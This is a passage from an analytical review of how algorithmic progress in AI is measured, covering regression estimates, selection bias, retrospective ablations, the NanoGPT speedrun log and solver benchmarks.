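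To convert this into a compute-equivalent gain, they calculated how much a Transformer's model size and dataset could shrink before its advantage disappeared. The gain was 7.2-fold at a budget of 10^25 FLOP (95 percent interval 3.3 to 45.7) and 6.6-fold at 10^22 FLOP.

The interval is wide partly because loss falls so slowly with scale in this regression, with exponents of 0.079 for model size and 0.029 for data. If both quantities shrink by the same factor, a 4.6 percent advantage would be worth a 3.3-fold saving in compute if nearly all the error came from limited model size, and a 26-fold saving if nearly all of it came from limited data.

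On a log scale, the 7.2-fold gain is about a fifth of the 22,000-fold total. Even if the total were known exactly, the interval would put the Transformer's share anywhere from 12 to 38 percent. In the published version, Ho and colleagues raised the estimate to 9.6-fold (90 percent interval: 4.3 to 34.5), but the summary of findings still gives a range of 3-fold to 46-fold, which matches the interval in the preprint.

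Gundlach and colleagues write that Ho and colleagues attributed a 60-fold gain to the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. Neither version of Ho and colleagues' paper contains such an estimate. The figure probably comes from a sentence in both versions that cites Hernandez and Brown's 61-fold gain in translation. Hernandez and Brown compared only two systems, built three years apart, so their figure includes other improvements made in between. Ho and colleagues' regression compares Transformers with many other designs and accounts for publication dates.

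The mix-up makes Gundlach and colleagues' result look more consistent with earlier work than it is. They estimate a 77-fold gain at 2017 compute levels and describe it as slightly larger than previous estimates, but it is about eight times the 9.6-fold estimate and lies above the intervals in both versions of the paper. The comparison is not exact, because the two studies differ in their tests, older models and compute budgets. Gundlach and colleagues also cite a separate estimate of 20-fold to 50-fold at around 10^19 FLOP, which is closer to theirs.

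Even the regression does not completely isolate the Transformer's effect. A regression cannot separate changes that nearly always occur together, and developers adopted smaller word pieces and broader training data at around the same time as the Transformer. Ho and colleagues also did not control for the length of the passages that models could process. When they tried to estimate progress without Transformers, the preprint's interval for the halving time ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months, so they could not tell from the remaining models whether efficiency had improved.

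The Transformer's contribution could also be larger than the regression estimate. If it allowed developers to use much more compute productively, some of the gains attributed to compute depended on the Transformer.

### When developers choose their own budgets

A regression of this kind treats all developers' methods as equally good in a given year. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) argues that this can make the estimated effects of compute and data too large or too small, because developers differ in the quality of their methods, know something about that quality from small experiments, and choose their budgets accordingly.

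Whitfill demonstrates the problem with a simplified version of Ho and colleagues' formula. It assumes that models are so large that only the amount of data limits performance, and that there is no irreducible loss:

ln L = ln B − β ln D − β_year (Y − Y₀) − βε

The new term, ε, is how much better or worse a developer's methods are than that year's trend. Analysts cannot observe it, so they fit the equation without it. If ε is correlated with dataset size, the estimates of β and of the rate of progress, β_year/β, will be wrong.

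The theorem makes four assumptions:

- Datasets grew over time.
- More data lowers loss (β is positive).
- Methods improved over time (β_year is positive).
- Any tendency for developers with better methods to use less data is not too strong. Formally, Cov(ln D, ε) > −V, where V is the variance of ln D after removing its time trend.

The direction of the bias then depends only on whether ε and ln D rise together. If developers with larger datasets also have better methods, the regression attributes some of the effect of the methods to the data, so the estimate of β is too high and the estimated rate of progress is too low. If they have worse methods, both errors reverse.

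Developers with better algorithms could plausibly use either more data or less. The skills needed to build a large dataset may go with skill in designing algorithms, but a developer with better methods may also win with a modest amount of data, while a weaker rival needs far more to match its performance.

Whitfill uses experiments to estimate roughly how large the bias is. When researchers hold the method fixed and vary the amount of data, β is about 0.37, whereas the preprint's regression gives 0.04. If the experimental value is right, Ho and colleagues overstated the rate of progress about ninefold. Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate, because the two values could differ for many other reasons.

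The correction divides the yearly growth rate on a log scale by nine, which reduces the total gain by much more than a factor of nine. Dividing the logarithm of 22,000 by nine leaves a total gain of about 3-fold. Gundlach and colleagues describe the correction as a reduction of about an order of magnitude, which a reader could easily take to mean that a 2,200-fold gain remains.

Selection would have to be extremely strong to explain the entire gap. In Whitfill's derivation, the regression's estimate of β equals the true value multiplied by 1 + Cov(ln D, ε)/V. If the true value is 0.37, an estimate of 0.04 requires Cov(ln D, ε)/V to be about −0.89. A developer with ten times the typical amount of data for the year would then have to use each token about eight times less efficiently.

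Developers' deliberate choices seem unlikely to produce such a strong pattern on their own, but differences in training text may also contribute. Many early models were trained only on text from the same collection as the test, while later ones were trained on much larger and more varied collections. Each token in the smaller datasets was probably more relevant to the test, which would also make larger datasets look less efficient.

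Ho and colleagues had already noticed that their exponents were lower than DeepMind's. They suggested that this was because about 80 percent of the models with known compute fell between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP, a range where DeepMind's scaling law and the older one by Kaplan and colleagues have similar slopes. They doubted that leaving out the irreducible loss explained the difference, because restoring it gave very similar exponents.

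Whitfill also ran simulations using the real dataset sizes and dates, with a true rate of progress of 45 percent a year. The regression estimated 16.5 percent when the correlation between data and methods was 0.5, and 93 percent when it was −0.5. Whitfill warns that the exact figures depend on the simulation's assumption about how much methods differ between developers.

In Epoch AI's newsletter, Ho accepted that the assumption of equal quality was "clearly false" and called the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". Ho still thinks efficiency improves several-fold a year, because different methods give similar rates and comparisons of individual models support them. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did substantially better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, which Ho converts into a gain of 2-fold to 5-fold a year. Including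 better data and improvements made after the main training run, Ho's best guess is about 10-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 50-fold.

The agreement between methods is weaker support than it seems, because nearly all of them use models whose developers chose their own budgets. The LLaMA comparisons partly avoid this problem. Each family uses one training method, so differences between developers cannot distort k. The problem remains in the next step, where the analyst tracks b across the leading models of different developers.

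To get around the problem, Whitfill suggests either looking for an event that changed developers' compute budgets without affecting the quality of their methods, or running experiments in which researchers set the compute and the algorithms themselves.

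## Running a retrospective ablation

In a retrospective ablation, researchers rebuild a system at a compute budget they choose, change one component, and measure how much more or less compute the changed system needs to reach the same performance. The result depends on what replaces the component and how carefully the researchers tune each version.

### The procedure

1. Choose a starting system. Researchers can add newer components to an old system or return a modern system's components to their older forms. Adding a component shows how much it would have helped at the time, while reverting one shows how much a modern system relies on it. The two results can differ because components interact.
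2. Choose a replacement for the removed component. This could be its predecessor, a simpler alternative or nothing at all. The predecessor is usually the best choice for attribution, because earlier systems rarely left the place empty.
3. Retune each version. The best learning rate for one version may be a poor one for another. Researchers should at least search for a new learning rate each time and give every version a similar number of trials.
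4. Fix the data and the target. Every version should train on the same data and take the same test. Language models also have to split text into tokens in the same way, or their losses are not comparable. The target has to be a level that every version can reach.
5. Repeat the runs. A random seed sets the initial parameters and the order of the training data, so two runs of the same version end with slightly different scores. A difference between versions means little unless it is clearly larger than the differences between seeds.
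6. Convert the result to a compute-equivalent gain.

The simplest conversion compares the number of training steps each version needs to reach the same loss. If the old version finishes a run of 50,000 steps at a certain loss and the new version reaches that loss after 25,000, the gain is 2, provided that each step uses the same compute. This can understate the gain if the learning rate falls during training. Loss drops quickly as the learning rate falls near the end of a run, and the new version is only halfway through its run when the two are compared. If its run had been planned to end at 25,000 steps, it would probably have reached a lower loss by then.

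A more reliable method, though a more expensive one, is to train the old version at several budgets and fit a curve to the results. Wen and colleagues did this in their comparison of optimizers. For each model size, they fitted a formula to AdamW's final losses:

L(D) = αD^(−B) + β

Here D is the number of training tokens, and α, B and β are fitted constants. They calculated how many tokens AdamW would need to match a rival optimizer's loss, then divided that by the number of tokens the rival used. Because the model size is fixed, this is also roughly the compute ratio. Some rivals need extra operations at each step, but a good implementation can keep this overhead below 10 percent.

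The choice of conversion can matter more than the component under test. When Gundlach and colleagues compared a modern Transformer with one resembling the 2017 original, they estimated a gain of 1.33× from curves fitted to many runs and 2.7× from individual training curves. These estimates differ by a factor of two, which is larger than the gain the researchers measured for any single component of the Transformer.

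### Modernizing a 1989 digit reader

In 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a network with 9,760 parameters to read handwritten digits from postal codes. Andrej Karpathy rebuilt it in 2022 and added newer techniques one after another. The training set had 7,291 images and the test set had 2,007.

| Version | Passes through the data | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun's published result | 23 | 5.00% |
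| Karpathy's rebuild | 23 | 4.09% |
| + a loss function designed for classification | 23 | 4.38% |
| + AdamW | 23 | 3.59% |
| + random shifts of the images by up to one pixel | 60 | 2.19% |
| + dropout and a newer activation function | 80 | 1.59% |

The changes cut the rebuild's error rate by 61 percent without adding images or making the finished network slower to run. However, the number of passes rose from 23 to 80, so training took about 3.5 times as much compute. Karpathy found that extra passes alone did little for the original network, which suggests that the newer techniques made the extra compute useful. The 1989 method might therefore never reach an error rate of 1.59 percent, however long it trained, so the experiment does not give a compute-equivalent gain.

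Some steps combine several changes. The last step added dropout, replaced the activation function (the formula each unit applies to its input) and lengthened training. Karpathy attributed most of the improvement to dropout after checking that the new activation function did little by itself in the original network.

The rebuild also shows how hard it can be to recover the reference algorithm. The original images are probably lost, so Karpathy used shrunken images from MNIST, a larger collection of handwritten digits. The 1989 paper was unclear about the initial parameters and did not describe some of the connections, so Karpathy had to guess. The rebuild's error rate was 0.91 points below the published one, a larger difference than the 0.79-point reduction from switching to AdamW.

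### Separating training recipes from network designs

Researchers often introduced new image classifiers along with new training methods, and sometimes compared them with older designs trained with older methods. To separate the effects of training and design, Bello, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting ResNets*, modernized the training of a 200-layer ResNet before making two small changes to its design. The table gives top-1 accuracy on ImageNet, averaged over two runs.

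| Change, in the order added | Accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Original recipe, 90 passes | 79.0% | |
| Smooth decline in the learning rate | 79.3% | +0.3 |
| 350 passes instead of 90 | 78.8% | −0.5 |
| Averaging the parameters over recent steps | 79.1% | +0.3 |
| Label smoothing (training towards slightly less certain answers) | 80.4% | +1.3 |
| Stochastic depth (randomly skipping layers) | 80.6% | +0.2 |
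| RandAugment (randomly distorting images) | 81.0% | +0.4 |
| Dropout | 80.7% | −0.3 |
| Lower weight decay (a weaker pull of the parameters towards zero) | 82.2% | +1.5 |
| Squeeze-and-excitation (a design change) | 82.9% | +0.7 |
| ResNet-D (a design change) | 83.4% | +0.5 |

The training changes accounted for 3.2 of the 4.4 points, or nearly three-quarters of the accuracy improvement. This share doesn't measure compute savings. The new recipe makes 3.9 times as many passes through the data, so some of its advantage comes from extra compute.

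The figures for individual steps are much less reliable than the total. Longer training lowered accuracy at first because the network began to memorize its training images, and it helped only once later steps prevented this. Dropout lowered accuracy until Bello and colleagues reduced the weight decay. That reduction added 1.5 points at that stage. In a separate comparison on the same network, it lowered accuracy by 0.8 points with no other safeguards against memorization in place, and raised it by only 0.2 points with four in place. Although that comparison used different test images, a step whose effect ranges from −0.8 to +1.5 points has no meaningful gain independent of the other steps.

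In *ResNet strikes back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) changed only the training recipe of ResNet-50, a smaller network in the same family. Their three recipes, A1 to A3, differ mainly in training length. The last column shows training compute, estimated from the number of passes over the data and the size of the images.

| Recipe | Passes | Accuracy | Compute relative to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
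| Original (2015) | 90 | 75.3% | 1 |
| PyTorch software library | 90 | 76.1% | 1 |
| Best earlier recipe in their comparison | 400 | 79.5% | 4.4 |
| A3 | 100, with smaller images | 78.1% | 0.6 |
| A2 | 300 | 79.8% | 3.3 |
| A1 | 600 | 80.4% | 6.7 |

The A3 recipe gives the clearest evidence of a compute saving. It beat the PyTorch version by 2 points with a little over half the compute, which implies that the recipe alone improved compute efficiency by a factor of more than 1.7. The comparison is slightly inexact because Wightman and colleagues tested their networks on a slightly wider crop of each image. A1 reached the highest accuracy but used almost seven times as much compute as the original, so its extra 5.1 points alone do not show that training became more efficient.

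They also trained the network with the A2 recipe 100 times, changing only the random seed. The standard deviation was about 0.1 points, and the run they had reported was 0.13 points better than the average. If the 200-layer network varies by as much, the 0.2-point gain from stochastic depth is only about twice the standard deviation between runs.

A comparison can be unfair even when every design is trained with the same recipe. Wightman and colleagues write accuracy as f(A, T, N), where A is the network's design, T the training recipe and N noise. The best T for one design may not be the best for another. For example, their A2 recipe gave a 152-layer ResNet 81.8 percent accuracy, but slightly stronger safeguards against memorization raised this to 82.4 percent. Ideally, each design would have its own best recipe, but finding them all would take too much compute.

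### Testing components of small language models

Gundlach and colleagues ran their component tests on a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, trained on about 20 tokens per parameter (roughly 1.6 × 10^15 FLOP). They tried three learning rates for each version, and more if the default was not the best. Their target was a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach.

| Older component | Newer component | Gain |
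|---|---|---|
| GeLU activation function | SwiGLU activation function | 1.17 |
| Sinusoidal positional encoding | Rotary positional encoding | 1.44 |
| Normalization after each block | Normalization before each block | 1.87 |
| Layer normalization | RMSNorm, a simpler form | 1.09 |
| Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) | AdamW | 1.67 |
| Older learning-rate schedules | Newer learning-rate schedules | under 1.05 |

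SwiGLU lets one part of a layer control how much of another part's output passes through. It needs extra parameters, and the gain of 1.17 accounts for them.

These gains correspond to small differences in loss. On the curve that Gundlach and colleagues fitted for their modern Transformer, a gain of 1.17 near the target lowers loss by about 0.05, and a gain of 1.05 lowers it by only 0.015. Noise between seeds or a slightly wrong learning rate could easily hide an effect that small.

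The target is also far from the performance of a useful language model. A loss of 5.3 corresponds to a perplexity of 200, so the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among 200 equally likely tokens. The models also process passages of only 128 tokens. Gundlach and colleagues expect the gain from rotary encoding to depend on passage length, since its inventors designed it to handle passages of longer and more flexible length.

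Gundlach and colleagues have revised their results since the paper first appeared. An earlier version gave AdamW a gain of 1.87, compared with 1.67 now. The abstract in the ICML 2026 programme still gives their older estimate of total progress, 6,930-fold, which is about twice the current 3,360-fold.

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) ran similar tests on larger models in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*. They added components to a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 at two sizes and trained each model for 50,000 steps. They then counted the steps each version needed to match the baseline's final loss.

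| Component added | Gain at about 50 million parameters | Gain at about 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Multi-query attention saves memory when the finished model generates text, and sparse attention limits how many earlier tokens each token can attend to. A gain below 1 means the component increased the compute needed.

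The two studies roughly agree on rotary encoding, since Gundlach and colleagues' gain of 1.44 lies between Sanderson and colleagues' two measurements. Gundlach and colleagues instead contrast their result with a gain of 1.7, which they cite from the same paper. Sanderson and colleagues calculated that number from the sizes of two published models rather than measuring it in a training run. The models had 110 million and 65 million parameters and performed about equally well after the same number of steps.

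The gains for normalization, 1.84 and 1.87, are similar only by coincidence. Sanderson and colleagues compared layer normalization with a baseline without it, while Gundlach and colleagues moved normalization from one side of each block to the other. The gain from normalization is therefore undefined until the researcher specifies what normalization is being compared with.

Some of Sanderson and colleagues' results for the larger model contradict their method. Sparse attention reached a loss of 3.418, well below the baseline's 3.542, so it must have matched the baseline within the 50,000 steps. By their definition, its gain should be at least 1, but they report 0.96. Multi-query attention has the same problem. These figures are weak evidence that either component wastes training compute.

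### How tuning changes the verdict

Melis and colleagues got record results from LSTMs using dropout settings that they recommended, but Gundlach and colleagues found that these settings made their own LSTM much worse. After Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate for both versions, the loss was 6.5 with dropout and 5.9 without it. By a rough calculation from their fitted LSTM curve, that difference is equivalent to about an eightfold increase in compute. If they had kept the historical settings, they would have greatly exaggerated the Transformer's advantage.

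The two results are compatible because the studies used different data. Melis and colleagues trained on small collections of text, which a network can memorize over many passes. Gundlach and colleagues used a much larger collection of web pages, where memorization is less of a risk and dropout mostly slows learning. A setting that suited a method in 2017 can therefore be wrong for it in a modern test.

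The gain from replacing SGD with Adam, the predecessor of AdamW, depends heavily on batch size, the number of training examples the model processes before each update. Researchers long thought that SGD was much worse for Transformers. Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025), in *Is your batch size the problem?*, found that SGD can perform about as well as Adam with small batches and well-tuned settings, including momentum (how much of each update carries over into the next). Gundlach and colleagues followed their advice and used high momentum and batches of 64, but AdamW still had a gain of 1.67 over SGD. SGD performed very badly when they used batches larger than 128.

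The same change of optimizer could therefore yield almost no gain at one batch size and a very large gain at another. Large batches matter because they let developers spread the work over many chips. Part of Adam's contribution may have been to make this possible, which would shorten training without reducing the number of operations.

Some researchers avoid retuning. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) tested more than 40 proposed changes to the Transformer on a 223-million-parameter model. They kept the settings the same for nearly every version because they thought a useful change should not depend on careful tuning. Most of the changes did not help. Among the exceptions, SwiGLU lowered the final loss from 1.838 to 1.789, and RMSNorm lowered it to 1.821 while making each step about 5 percent faster.

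Most of the successful changes were small adjustments, added parameters, slowed training, or had been developed in the codebase that Narang and colleagues used for their tests. To check their code for mistakes, they wrote to the inventors of 12 techniques. Six replied, and all confirmed that the code was correct.

They also tested whether tuning could fix one of the failures, the Universal Transformer, which applies the same block to a text repeatedly. With the shared settings, its loss was 2.40, compared with 2.182 for the standard Transformer after the same number of steps. Only two of the 25 other configurations they tried improved on 2.40. The better one reached 2.265, which closed about three-fifths of the gap. But it applied the block only twice instead of 16 times, so tuning helped mainly by removing most of the repetition that defines the design.

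In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with 19 mostly newer changes, again with shared settings. Their models had 1.2 billion parameters, and they measured average accuracy on 12 tests instead of loss. Six changes scored clearly above the range they expected from random variation, six scored clearly below it and seven were inconclusive. After a correction for the number of comparisons, only two improvements remained: Softpick, a variant of attention, and HybridNorm, a different arrangement of normalization. At 3 billion parameters, the model with HybridNorm failed to train in all three attempts.

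Shared settings show whether a change will help a developer who adds it to an existing system without further work. They are less suitable for attributing past progress, because the compute-equivalent gain compares methods at their most efficient. A change may fail with shared settings but save compute after proper tuning, or it may succeed partly because the settings suit the old method badly.

Wen and colleagues instead tuned every optimizer separately. They changed one setting at a time, kept the new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and continued until no further change helped. The best values differed widely between optimizers. Lion, a relative of AdamW, worked best with a weight decay of about 0.6, compared with about 0.1 for AdamW, so using the same value for both would have put one of them at a disadvantage.

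### Signs of a weak ablation

- The researchers tuned the new method but took the old method's settings from an earlier paper, as in several claims of twofold speedups over AdamW. The inventors of SOAP tuned AdamW separately, and Wen and colleagues found that their more modest claim of 1.4-fold was the closest to the true gain.
- Only the inventors report a large gain. Gundlach and colleagues found that papers introducing a technique usually gave much higher estimates than later papers that used it as a point of comparison.
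- A flaw elsewhere in the set-up holds back the baseline. The inventors of an optimizer called Sophia did tune AdamW's learning rate, but their code did not fully shuffle the training data, which made the best rate for AdamW much lower than it should have been. With proper shuffling, Wen and colleagues found no significant speedup from Sophia for models below 0.5 billion parameters.
- The test leaves out part of the innovation. Zhao and colleagues found that hyper-connections, which carry several streams of information between layers, lowered accuracy by 2 points. However, their codebase did not support one part of the original design, so they tested only a simplified version.
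- The batch size or model size is far from normal use. Wen and colleagues found that Muon beat another optimizer, Mars, while a rival study found the reverse. They attribute most of the disagreement to batch size: at least 400,000 tokens in their own tests, and 100,000 or fewer in the other study's most thoroughly tuned ones.
- Many comparisons depend on one baseline run. At 3 billion parameters, seven of the changes that Zhao and colleagues tested beat the baseline by 0.9 to 1.7 points, compared with 0.2 to 0.9 points in the smaller model. They trained the larger baseline only once, and an unlucky run would make all seven changes look better.
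- The researchers test many changes but have too few runs to identify the real improvements. Zhao and colleagues' correction for multiple comparisons assumes that three baseline runs reveal the exact amount of random variation. A test that allows for the small number of runs puts the probability of a difference as large as Softpick's arising by chance at 0.5 percent. Multiplied by 19 comparisons, this becomes about 10 percent, so even their best result is uncertain.
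- The researchers measure only loss. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, replacing the standard attention formula with one called sigmoid attention raised loss by just 2.4 percent but cut average accuracy by 16 points. The gap was much smaller for changes to other parts of the network, so loss may still be an adequate measure for those.

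## Using logs that record one change at a time

Some projects keep a target fixed and log each change that lets a system reach it faster. These logs fall between the historical record and a retrospective ablation. Like an ablation, each entry compares two systems that have the same target and usually differ in only a few ways. But developers make the comparison when they adopt the change, so it measures what the change added to the best system at the time.

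### The NanoGPT speedrun

The main example for language models is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small model as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The target is a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a collection of web text. Andrej Karpathy's copy of GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters, reached that loss after 45 minutes in May 2024.

The contest's code page, *Modded-NanoGPT*, lists three rules:

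- Entrants must leave the streams of training and test tokens unchanged.
- They must submit enough runs to show that their average loss is 3.28 or lower, at a significance level of 0.01. Changes that affect only the speed of execution are exempt.
- They may not add compiler settings, which can save a few seconds of training but take more than half an hour to prepare.

Many new methods lower the loss, and entrants then shorten training until the loss is back at the target. For example, *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes how three Yale students added an adjustable gate to the attention mechanism, which let them cut 30 training steps and lower the record by 0.6 seconds, to 81.2 seconds. The contest's log doesn't include the dozens of other experiments they ran that failed.

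*N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) set the latest record by cutting the time from 39.9 to 6.7 seconds. The table shows some of the steps.

| Date | Change | Training time | Time saved | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Rotary encoding and a tuned learning rate | 45 → 31.4 min | 13.6 min | 1.43 |
| October 2024 | Muon optimizer | 31.4 → 24.9 min | 6.5 min | 1.26 |
| October 2024 | Newer version of PyTorch | 13.1 → 12.0 min | 1.1 min | 1.09 |
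| November 2024 | FlexAttention, with much longer passages | 7.2 → 5.03 min | 2.2 min | 1.43 |
| September 2025 | FlashAttention 3 and two other changes | 168.7 → 163.9 s | 4.8 s | 1.03 |
| January 2026 | Bigram hash embedding | 104.9 → 99.3 s | 5.6 s | 1.06 |
| Mid to late 2026 | At least six changes at once | 67.6 → 39.9 s | 27.7 s | 1.69 |
| October 2026 | N-gram hints | 39.9 → 6.7 s | 33.2 s | 5.95 |

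Training became about 400 times faster in 29 months. Each change's share of the gain depends heavily on whether the gain is measured in seconds saved or on a log scale. The June 2024 step accounts for 30 percent of the gain in seconds but 6 percent on a log scale, while the n-gram hints account for 1 percent in seconds and 30 percent on a log scale.

### Old ideas in a new contest

The log records when someone adopted a change, which may be years after its invention. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, classified the 77 records set by March 2026, when training was 31 times faster than at the start. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries contributed a factor of 6.7, and adaptations of existing work contributed a factor of 3.0. Ideas that originated in the contest contributed a factor of 1.6, or about 14 percent of the total speedup on a logarithmic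 scale. The classification depends on one researcher's judgement, with help from an AI model.

The yearly rate of progress therefore depends on the period the analyst chooses. A 31-fold gain between May 2024 and March 2026 is 6.5-fold a year. But many of the techniques already existed when the contest began, and Karpathy's starting point was a copy of a 2019 model. An essay from Gundlach and colleagues' team, *measuring the dark energy of ai progress*, spreads roughly the same gain over the seven years from 2019 to 2026, which gives 1.6-fold a year.

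Later records have made that figure out of date. Over the same seven years, a time of 39.9 seconds would imply a 1.8-fold speedup per year, and 6.7 seconds would imply 2.4-fold.

### Fewer operations or faster execution

The contest measures wall-clock time, while a compute-equivalent gain is measured in operations. The number of training tokens gives a rough way to separate the two. Karpathy's version needed 10 billion tokens and the October 2025 record needed 0.73 billion, a 13.7-fold reduction, while training time fell 19-fold. For a model of fixed size, operations are roughly proportional to tokens, so most of the speedup came from doing less computation. The remaining factor of 1.4 includes both faster execution and savings in operations per token, for example from removing layers.

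In their essay, Gundlach and colleagues' team use AI models to estimate the number of operations behind each record. They conclude that everything except the fall in operations contributed a factor of only about 1.1 by early 2026. One reason is that Karpathy's software was already highly optimized.

That net factor of 1.1 is lower than the product of just a few individual entries. Three PyTorch upgrades alone multiply to 1.13, and a switch to a less precise number format for some calculations contributes another factor of 1.05. The figures can still be consistent, because some changes that reduce operations also make each step slower.

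Bigram hash embedding, which gives the model a learned vector for each pair of neighbouring tokens, may be an example. ClassicLarry (2026), in *New Record*, used it to cut training from 1,765 steps to 1,600, or 9 percent fewer. Training time fell by only 5 percent because the average step took about 4 percent longer. The same submission also fixed a bug from an earlier record, and that fix accounted for 0.5 of the 5.6 seconds saved.

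Engineering accounted for a larger share of the gains in mid-2025. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* credits about 19 seconds of savings to machine-learning changes and 9 to engineering. These categories do not separate reducing the number of operations from running them faster, because the machine-learning changes include wider use of a less precise number format.

Contestants can measure pure engineering gains very precisely. dhruvji's *Removing H2D Movement in Bigram Hash Embedding* avoided a transfer of data to the graphics chips and cut the average time from 98.13 to 97.91 seconds. The standard deviation between runs was only 0.05 to 0.07 seconds.

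However, changes in software and timing rules can shift the whole series. When the organisers changed how they timed runs in early 2025, the current record rose from 2.933 to 2.997 minutes with no change to the method. It rose again to 3.014 with a newer version of PyTorch. During this second re-timing, the contest's founder, Keller Jordan, also changed a setting for the output layer's number format. The next four records changed only the implementation, so their entrants did not have to test the loss. Later tests showed that at least two of these records averaged a loss of 3.281, just above the target, most likely because of Jordan's change.

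### What the order of adoption hides

Each entry shows how much a change helped given the changes before it, but not whether it still helps after later ones. The log contains clear cases of changes that stopped helping.

Adding up the log's entries can give credit both for a change and for undoing it. A language model converts tokens into vectors at its input and vectors into predictions at its output, and the same parameters can do both jobs. In November 2024, using separate parameters cut training time from 12.0 to 10.8 minutes. About a year later, sharing them again, along with some retuning, cut it from 127.7 to 124.5 seconds. Soon afterwards, contestants shared the parameters for the first two-thirds of training and then separated them, as part of a package of changes that saved another 2.9 seconds.

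Similarly, in 2026, adopting a form of hyper-connections saved 0.7 seconds, and replacing it with something simpler four records later saved another 0.7 seconds. An ablation of the current system would give the original change no credit, because the system no longer includes it.

Averaging over different orders of adoption would need many training runs that nobody did during the contest. Researchers can still do some of them because the code for past records is public. flukeskywalker's *modded-nanoGPT-remixed* rearranges the contest's techniques to get stronger plain baselines, since the original sequence mixes software upgrades with changes to the network.

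Some entries also include too many changes to divide the speedup among them. The step from 67.6 to 39.9 seconds combined a way of calculating the output that takes less compute, lower-precision arithmetic, a large table of n-grams, a new set of optimizers, fewer layers and a faster way to launch each training step. The log records only their combined speedup, a factor of 1.69.

Even a description of a single change can be wrong. METR reports that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for the attention window, a bug that human contestants missed for months before an AI agent called Station found it.

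### Can AI agents reproduce the gains?

Anyone with the right hardware can rerun a record's code, but recreating the improvement from a description is harder. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) tested whether AI agents could do it, using 19 tasks drawn from the contest's history. In each task, an agent received the code for one record and tried to match the speed of the next, with either no hint or one of three kinds of hint.

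*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* tested agents that used reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. The agents usually fell short of the human speedups, even when the hints described the exact code changes. The original code did achieve those speedups, so the shortfall was a limitation of the agents of the time and not evidence against the records.

Agents have improved since then, and by April 2026 the official history listed four records as joint work by agents and people. METR judged that none of the four involved a deep new idea. It also notes that the agents' training data may have included relevant ideas, and that nobody has disclosed how many attempts failed.

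Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compares 153 autonomous runs by 18 models on the optimizer version of the contest, which counts training steps instead of seconds. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, closed 82 percent of the gap between the starting point and the human record. Prime Intellect found that the agents were very good at tuning and combining known methods but struggled to come up with new ones. They needed new human records to keep improving.

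### A small target

The largest speedup in the log is also the hardest to interpret. Brunborg used the machine's ordinary processors, which earlier contestants had left mostly idle, to build a table of which tokens tend to follow each n-gram (a sequence of n tokens) in 37 billion tokens of training text. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them.

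The hints help most with text that repeats word for word. On some rare passages, including quotations from *Moby-Dick* and the Bible, the record model has a loss of 0.03 to 0.19, compared with 3.4 to 4.6 for a model without hints. But most of the overall gain comes from more ordinary phrases.

This sixfold speedup is not a sixfold compute-equivalent gain in the usual sense. The table draws on far more text than the model trains on, and counting only the model's training operations would leave out the work of building the table. Larger models also memorize more text on their own, so they might benefit less from the hints.

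Earlier improvements carried over to somewhat larger models. A second track of the contest uses a 350-million-parameter model, which originally took 5.8 hours to train. In January 2025, Jordan applied the methods from the small-model track and cut this to 29.3 minutes, a 12-fold speedup, compared with the 15-fold speedup the small model had reached by then.

Jordan also used an October 2024 version of the methods to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, for $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's version. The methods therefore cut the cost by a factor of about 2.5, while the small model trained about 3.5 times faster at that point. These two figures are only loosely comparable because the targets differ, but both scale-ups suggest that the gain was somewhat smaller in larger models.

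Jordan accepts that some of the techniques probably won't work at large scale, particularly those that impose extra structure on the network. Others have already been used outside the contest. According to METR, the developers of the much larger models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 used Muon, and Karpathy adopted many of the contest's improvements in nanochat. Willison (2026) describes how nanochat's training costs have fallen.

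### Rerunning old optimization software

Optimization software offers a longer record, because researchers can run old and new versions on the same problems. A linear program is a problem of finding the best value of some quantity, such as cost, when both the quantity and the constraints are linear. In a mixed-integer program, some of the variables must be whole numbers, which usually makes the problem much harder.

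*The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) cites an estimate that mixed-integer solvers became 780,000 times faster between 1991 and 2015, not counting hardware improvements. That is about 1.8-fold a year. *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) presents a similar history of two leading commercial solvers, CPLEX and Gurobi, from 1990 to 2019.

Hernandez and Brown point out that the chief executive of Gurobi designed and analysed the benchmark behind one such 21-year comparison, and had an incentive to show rapid progress. But each solver had a maximum search time, which older solvers probably reached more often. This would make them look faster than they were and the measured gain too small.

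Koch and colleagues (2022) separated the effects of software and hardware by running solvers from around 2001 on modern computers and solvers from 2020 on old ones. According to Erdil and Besiroglu's summary, hardware became about 20 times faster, while algorithms improved about 9-fold for linear programs and 50-fold for mixed-integer programs. On a log scale, algorithms therefore account for 42 percent of the progress on linear programs and 57 percent on mixed-integer programs.

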